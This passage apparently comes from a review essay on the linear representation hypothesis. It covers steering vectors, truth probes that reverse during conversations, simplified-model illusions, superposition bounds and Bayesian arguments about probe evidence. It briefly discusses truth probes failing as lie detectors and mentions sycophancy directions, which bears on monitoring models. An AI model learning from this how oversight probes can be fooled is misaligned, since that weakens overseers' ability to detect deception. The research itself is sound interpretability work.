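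Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. But the cosines between the differences could also be low if every difference were the same vector v plus a lot of unrelated variation, and v would then still be the right direction for every question. That explanation makes it harder to explain why steering can push the model the wrong way, since every test question receives the same vector and the variation in the training data has mostly averaged out.

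Braun tried to fix the problem by adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, in seven combinations. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they performed about equally well on average, and steering still moved the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others. The limit therefore seems to come from how the model represents the behaviour rather than from a badly chosen direction, although Braun tested only one model and one kind of steering.

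In the same study, trained linear classifiers separated the matching and non-matching activations almost completely, even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. But Braun measured this on the 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so by Cover's count a linear classifier can fit almost any labels to that few activations. Without a test on held-out activations, the result is little evidence that a probe can read behaviours that a vector can't steer.

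### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A probe's range includes the kind of context in which the model reads the input, and researchers often don't vary that context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on Google's language model Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to generic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They scored each probe on new questions by its margin, which is its output for the factual answer minus its output for the non-factual one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the probe's output is higher overall for the non-factual answers.

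Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on science questions turned negative. One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both.

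The researchers then replayed longer conversations to the model before asking the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still worked on generic questions, but its margin turned negative on questions related to the conversation. In the first conversation, for example, the activations for the claim that the model has subjective experiences moved to the "factual" side. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth each time the model switched sides.

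The model's answers also changed. The share of factual answers fell from 78% to zero for questions about chakras and from 86% to 36% for questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% for general science. In these conversations, the probe therefore approximated the model's output more closely than it approximated the label the researchers had trained it on. But the output can't fully explain the probe's behavior, because the researchers had trained this probe to ignore one way of reversing the output.

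Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model is playing a role rather than changing what it believes. To support this, they compare the conversations with science-fiction stories the model had written. A story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect on the activations. One about a conscious language model had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much weaker one than the conversations had.

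In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason for models to have a truth direction, which may help explain the reversal. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, because this helped it predict the text that followed. If directions in large models have a similar origin, they may track whatever helps predict the rest of a conversation, which could differ from the truth when the model claims to be a god.

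The representation could be linear despite the reversal. The model might have a linear feature for "what the current speaker would assert", which agrees with the truth in ordinary prompts. The probe would then resemble the "black disc" probe in Othello, which was nearly perfect as long as black was to move. Whether or not the representation is linear, the probe would fail as a lie detector in the conversations where people most need one.

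The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, and the study covers only a handful of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in some conversations, as in the example where c changes sign. But the steering changed activations before the model answered, whereas the probes read activations during the answer, so the two don't test the same representations.

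### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested approximations of a model's computation in a setting where they could control exactly what was unfamiliar to the model. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences such as ([]{}), using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with a second-layer attention head, which compares a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier one.

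Friedman and colleagues simplified this head by projecting its queries and keys onto a few main directions, a standard step in interpretability research. With only four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On sequences with new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. The removed directions had hardly mattered on familiar patterns, so testing only on those patterns could not have shown that they were important for new ones.

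Another simplification had the opposite error. The researchers forced the head to attend only to its best match instead of spreading its attention over several positions. This version matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied this version would have overestimated how well the original model handles deep nesting.

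Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models that they trained to predict the next character in Java code and tested on deeper nesting and other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest the gaps may be larger where a model must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer.

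The researchers put these simplifications inside the model and compared the resulting predictions, which distinguishes them from probes. This is a stricter test than most probes are given, and the four-dimensional version still passed it on familiar data. Held-out examples of the same kind as the training data can measure an approximation's error on that kind of data, but they can't show where the approximation stops being accurate.

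### When an approximation has failed

The approximation view explains why probes can be useful even if the strong LRH is false. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats a translation as correct only needs a probe with a small error on translations. That probe would still be useful if the activations curved elsewhere, or if the model represented a company's CEO in some other way. A probe's usefulness is therefore weak evidence for the strong LRH.

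The main objection is that calling a probe an approximation can excuse any failure. Marks and Tegmark mention earlier truth probes that failed on statements containing the word "not". A defender could say that negated statements lie outside those probes' range, and say the same about conversations on consciousness, or about the one-third of questions that a steering vector moves the wrong way. If the range is defined as wherever the probe works, no result could count against the approximation.

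To avoid this, researchers have to state the target, the acceptable error and the range before they run the test. When the target is the label, the formation clause from Lee and colleagues does this with a tolerance ε and a distribution of inputs D. For a claim about the computation, researchers would also need to state which changes to the activation it covers, how large they can be and where they can start. For example, they could predict that the truth direction from statements about cities will have an effect of at least 0.5 on Spanish translations, in both directions. In the 13B model, the difference between averages would have passed this test, but the logistic regression would have failed.

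It is even better to set the range using something other than the probe's own successes. The frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found are a promising example, because anyone with access to the training data can count how often two names occur together before testing whether the relation between them is linear. Braun's measure of directional agreement could play a similar role for steering vectors, since it requires only the training pairs. Both rules were derived from existing results, so they still need to be tested on new relations and behaviours.

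The pendulum comparison also fits probes less exactly than it fits the maps that Hernandez and colleagues computed. The pendulum formula is the first term in a series, and the next term gives the size of the error before anyone measures a swing. F has further terms too, and researchers can estimate the error by tracking how the Jacobian changes from one subject to another, as Hernandez and colleagues did when they found that their slope was too shallow. A probe fitted to labels does not come from such a series. Its weights depend on the training data as well as the model, and some probes, like the one that reads t from the parabola, have no error to estimate. Researchers can therefore find an ordinary probe's range only by testing it on the kinds of input they care about.

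## From some linear features to all features

Using successful probes to support the strong LRH requires generalizing from the concepts researchers have probed for to those they haven't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the success of linear probes across many models and concepts as evidence for the weaker form only. Whether that is too cautious depends on how researchers chose the concepts and what they would have seen if the strong form were false.

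### Smith's case against the strong form

Smith objects to treating the directions found so far as typical of how a network handles information. Researchers found them with probes and sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find directions, so even a long list of directions is little evidence about anything those methods can't detect.

The tools could miss tacit knowledge, which a system acts on although no part of the system stands for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A spreadsheet, by contrast, represents a price explicitly, because one cell stands for it. Smith's example of tacit knowledge is the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A, some variable records the choice, but the network may not represent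 the reason. In that case, a probe could not find a representation of the reason.

Smith also argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. A network could store an explicit rule for how knights move, but it would then need a way to apply the rule. If that were another stored rule, it would need a way to apply that one too. So part of the network must produce the right result without consulting a stored rule.

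A defender of the strong LRH can reply that the hypothesis is about features and that tacit knowledge isn't a feature. This reply saves the hypothesis, but it implies that a complete list of features wouldn't fully describe the model. That is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the proposal to establish that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. If a model can pursue a goal without representing it, as bacteria do, a list with no dangerous features wouldn't show that the model is safe. Smith thinks looking for directions is still a good way to find examples of worrying behaviour, since one example is informative by itself.

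The strong form also affects how researchers interpret gaps in what they have found. After training a sparse autoencoder with 34 million directions, Anthropic's researchers suggested that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. People expect this partly because language models can recall facts for which nobody has found a direction. Smith points out that the expectation follows only if every fact a model can recall has its own direction, which is the claim in dispute.

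In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He based this on another regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature gets its meaning. He thinks this probably refutes versions of the hypothesis in which every direction has a single meaning that humans can understand. He finds the claim that models compute with directions, whatever those directions mean, more defensible, but he doubts it too. The strong LRH makes only this second claim, so his firmer verdict applies only partly to it. He also became more cautious about the weak form. He wrote that the existence of some examples is uncontroversial, but that one could call it a leap to go from there to "some or many features".

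### How both forms can escape refutation

Lee and colleagues consider the weak form of the hypothesis harder to deal with because no counterexample can refute it. By their classification, more papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method than test it. The papers that assume it often cite evidence about a different layer or feature. Studies may also use the same name for different features. For example, one study of "gender" compares words such as "king" and "queen", while another looks at stereotypes in sentences about nurses. The models also keep changing, which Lee and colleagues contrast with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers collect evidence.

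Smith's definition of the strong form allows for "the vast majority" of features to be directions, rather than all of them, so one counterexample, such as weekdays represented as a circle, doesn't refute it. To test it, we would need to know what share of features are linear, which requires a way to count them. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. We could count six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. Without a rule for choosing, nobody can say whether the curved representations that researchers have found are 1% of a model's features or 30%.

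Smith mentions one testable prediction. If a model has a fixed set of linear features, a large enough sparse autoencoder should converge on that set. When he wrote, he knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

### How much one success should change our minds

Suppose we are comparing the strong LRH with a mixed picture, in which a model represents many features, but not all, as directions. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a linear probe for a randomly chosen concept succeeds with probability 0.95 if the strong LRH is true and 0.8 if the mixed picture is true. The second number is high because many features are linear in the mixed picture too, and because linear probes often succeed on features that aren't.

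If we start with a 20% belief in the strong LRH, one success raises it to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83,

or about 23%. By Bayes' rule, the success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19.

The same success is much stronger evidence that the activations contain linear information on this concept. If a probe would succeed 95% of the time when that information is present and 5% of the time when it is absent, a success multiplies the odds that it is present by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A successful probe can therefore settle whether the activations contain linear information on one concept while barely changing the odds that all concepts are represented linearly.

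Twenty independent successes would multiply the odds by 1.1875²⁰, or about 31, and raise the probability of the strong LRH from 20% to 89%. So if researchers drew concepts at random and their probes kept succeeding, the hypothesis would gain substantial support.

Actual successes are not independent in this way, partly because several can come from the same directions. Suppose each colour and shape in Smith's network has its own coordinate, equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can detect a red circle by checking whether the red and circle coordinates add up to more than 1.5. The same method works for the other eight combinations, so six directions are enough for 15 successful probes, one for each colour, shape and combination.

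The other problem is that researchers choose concepts that are easy to name and label. In the mixed picture, these may be exactly the concepts that tend to be linear, for instance because they are common in the training data, which Merullo and colleagues found to go with linearity. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that easily named concepts are special in this way, in which case probes for them succeed 95% of the time, and a 50% chance that they aren't, in which case probes succeed 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, so the first success counts for as much as before. But the probability of 20 successes in a row is now

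0.5 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65²⁰ ≈ 0.18

under the mixed picture, compared with 0.36 under the strong LRH. The odds only double, and the 20% belief rises to 33% instead of 89%. Further successes of the same kind would add almost nothing, because they have already ruled out the 65% possibility and can't distinguish the two that remain.

A failed probe is stronger evidence than a successful one. A failure has a probability of 0.05 under the strong LRH and 0.2 under the mixed picture, so it divides the odds in favor of the strong LRH by four and cancels about eight successes. If the mixed picture were true, we would expect four failures among 20 randomly chosen concepts, and the 20 results together would reduce the odds to about a sixteenth of their starting value. Anyone who counts published successes therefore needs to know how many failed probes researchers never published.

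### Theoretical reasons to expect linearity

A theoretical reason for networks to represent features linearly would, unlike a list of probes, also apply to concepts that nobody has tested. The basic argument, from Elhage and colleagues, is that later layers read activations by taking weighted sums. Two more recent papers try to turn arguments like this into theorems.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linearity to how models learn to predict the next token. In their simplified version of language, each token corresponds to one combination of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. A token's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), as in the final-layer formula that Park and colleagues used.

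Suppose that the odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves sex open. Then

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for every such context, because both sides equal the logarithm of those odds. The two differences can disagree only in directions that none of these contexts uses, so for those contexts they are the same vector.

Real contexts rarely have equal odds, so Jiang and colleagues also prove a result without that assumption. When a context rules out a token, training pushes the token's probability towards zero, which requires ever larger dot products. For each pair of tokens that differ in one concept, gradient descent, the standard training method, must find a difference vector that separates the contexts where the concept is true from those where it is false. This problem is the same for every pair, so the difference vectors all end up pointing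 in the same direction, the one that separates the contexts by the widest margin. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with only two contexts.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared directions computed from contexts with directions computed from tokens. Directions for matching concepts were better aligned than those for unrelated ones, but much less aligned than in the simulations. They attribute this partly to the complexity of real language and partly to the possibility that abstract concepts aren't one-dimensional. The second explanation would weaken the case for the strong form of the hypothesis. Their theory also assumes that every concept is binary, so it leaves open whether a model would store a date or a character count along a straight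 line.

This proof, like those by Park and colleagues, applies only to the final layer. Lee and colleagues observe that in experiments, probes tend to be most accurate and steering most effective in the middle of a model. One study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, found that both worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. If the output formula were the main cause of linearity, we would expect linearity to be clearest at the final layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

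*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an argument that also applies to earlier layers. Attention heads copy information from one token to another by multiplying activations by a matrix, and the final layer uses another matrix to produce the output. The paper proves that any feature read through such a matrix must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. This is because, if the reading w·h depends only on the feature's value, the activations h from two contexts with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

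But the theorem covers only features defined as linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can recover them. On the parabola h = (t, t²), the feature t meets this definition, with weights w = (1, 0). The proof splits the activation into a relevant part, (t, 0), and a remainder, (0, t²), which counts as unrelated variation even though t determines it completely. The theorem therefore establishes little more than a successful probe does.

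Their experiments are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the names of countries with descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads, the names were on average more similar to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of other countries. This is evidence that some information about a country keeps its direction when the wording changes, at least for the five countries they tested.

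In another experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe also succeeded. They conclude that activations must have linear structure if the component that reads them is linear, but may or may not have it if that component is nonlinear.

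That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the strong LRH. The probe succeeded when the numbers formed circles, so linear readability didn't require one direction per feature. The nonlinear output network also resembles the feed-forward blocks in every ordinary transformer, which read activations through a small neural network. If nonlinear reading allows other formats at the output, it should allow them in the middle layers too. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used for nonlinear steps, such as determining which tokens a head attends to, may not follow their theorem.

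Defenders of linearity can also try to explain the counterexamples. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a circle of months can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features. In this explanation, the model has 12 month features with overlapping directions, and a text about March activates only one of them. This would fit the finding by Gupta and colleagues that weekdays form seven separate states. But adding features can make any representation fit the formula, as with t² on the parabola, so the explanation needs independent evidence that the model treats the values as separate features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also grants that some features may be exceptions to mathematical linearity, because they store a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction.

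### What happens after the linear read

John Hewitt, who co-wrote the paper on control tasks, criticizes arguments from architecture in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The residual stream is the running activation of a token, to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Because the stream is a sum, people often call it linear and use this to justify steering vectors and similar methods.

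Hewitt objects that each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones. If we add a vector v at layer 10, the activation at layer 20 contains v, but it also contains changes to what the layers in between add, and those changes are not a simple function of v. Hewitt also notes that one can write any network's activation as a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, by giving the latest layer a weight of one and the others a weight of zero, so the fact that an activation is a sum does not by itself guarantee that the network represents all features linearly.

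Hewitt makes a similar point about the linear read, writing that a function that starts with a linear transformation "is no more linear for it". The cat network shows why this matters for the argument from Elhage and colleagues. No linear probe can read "cats or happy, but not both" from its activations. But a single feed-forward block with two neurons can compute

max(0, h₁ − 2h₂) + max(0, 2h₂ − h₁),

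which is 1 for texts with exactly one of the two features and 0 for the rest. The next layer can therefore use a property in one step even if no linear probe can find it. Each neuron still reads a weighted sum of the activation, but that is true of every network, and it doesn't require the sums to match anything we would recognize as a feature.

Hewitt takes no position on the LRH in his note, which is about architecture. He accepts that adding vectors changes some high-level concepts in useful ways, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to such additions. That would be a reason to expect a good deal of linearity, but researchers would still have to check each case.

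### Linear features that defeat a linear probe

As the earlier travel example showed, a probe can fail even when the feature is linear. This happens in superposition, when a model stores more features than it has dimensions and the active features interfere with one another's readings.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to keep this interference small. Suppose it stores m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are active at once. Give each feature a vector aᵢ of length 1, and use the same vector as its probe. The reading for feature i is then

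aᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. If every product aᵢ·aⱼ is smaller in size than μ, the total error is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k therefore keeps it below ε. Vectors with random entries of ±1/√d meet this condition for all pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

About k² log m dimensions are therefore enough to store m features with k active at once. For a million features with ten active at once, an error below 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 26,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of stored features adds about 1,100 dimensions, but doubling the number of active features quadruples the total.

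Choosing the vectors more cleverly can't help much, because Garg and colleagues also prove that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary. The products bᵢ·aⱼ of all probe vectors and encoding directions form an m × m table, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the probes to work. If d is small, the table has low rank, which forces some other entries to be large. Garg and colleagues show that some probe must then have large products with the encoding directions of at least 2k other features. At least k of these products have the same sign, so a text that activates exactly k of the corresponding features makes the probe's reading too inaccurate. A nonlinear method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions to recover the same features.

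These bounds cover every possible combination of active features, including very unlucky ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed combination with randomly chosen directions. The errors then have random signs and mostly cancel, so without noise it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With the same numbers as before, this gives about 1,500 dimensions instead of 26,000. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could have 26 of its million features active at once and still allow accurate linear readings 99% of the time.

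But the feature directions in trained models aren't random. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, which makes both easier to read when they appear together. The similarity doesn't help when one appears without the other, as in a text about Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection between the theory and real language models speculative.

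The cat network can show how an unusual combination defeats a probe. Add the feature "about travel" again, this time with the encoding direction (−1, 1), and allow at most two features per text:

| Text | Activation | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | (0, 0) | −0.5 | no cats |
| cats | (1, 0) | 0.5 | cats |
| happy | (1, 1) | −0.5 | no cats |
| travel | (−1, 1) | −2.5 | no cats |
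| cats and happy | (2, 1) | 0.5 | cats |
| happy and travel | (0, 2) | −2.5 | no cats |
| cats and travel | (0, 1) | −1.5 | no cats (wrong) |

If the data contains only the first six kinds of text, the probe classifies every training and held-out example correctly. It fails on the seventh kind, texts about travelling with cats, and no other linear probe can get all seven right. The activation for travelling with cats, (0, 1), lies halfway between those for "happy" and "travel", so a linear probe's output there is the average of its outputs for those two. If both are below zero, this output must be too. Yet the cat feature is completely linear, since adding cats always moves the activation by (1, 0), and a lookup of the seven activations would identify cats every time.

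*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated data, using different combinations of features for training and testing. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time on new combinations. A nonlinear method, which learns the encoding directions and then searches each activation separately for a few features that add up to it, reached 92%. Given the true directions, it reached about 97% even with 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information. When it had to learn the directions, it fell behind the linear probe once there were many more than 500 features.

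Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that real models face this problem, using an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. However, these estimates assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1. The lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove doesn't apply here either, because with these numbers it requires an error tolerance above 2.2, which is more than the whole range of the features. With ten active features instead of 100, the same formulas give about 115 and 500 dimensions, so 4,096 would be more than enough for either method. The conclusion therefore depends on how many features are active at once in a real model, which nobody has established.

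On real activations, linear probes did almost as well as the nonlinear method. For Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.8% for the nonlinear method. But these datasets don't withhold any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. So nobody has yet shown this kind of failure in a language model.

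If superposition can hide a linear feature from a probe, the 0.95 chance of success under the strong LRH in the Bayesian example may be too high. At 0.9, a failure would halve the odds instead of dividing them by four, and 20 independent successes would multiply the odds by about 11 instead of 31.
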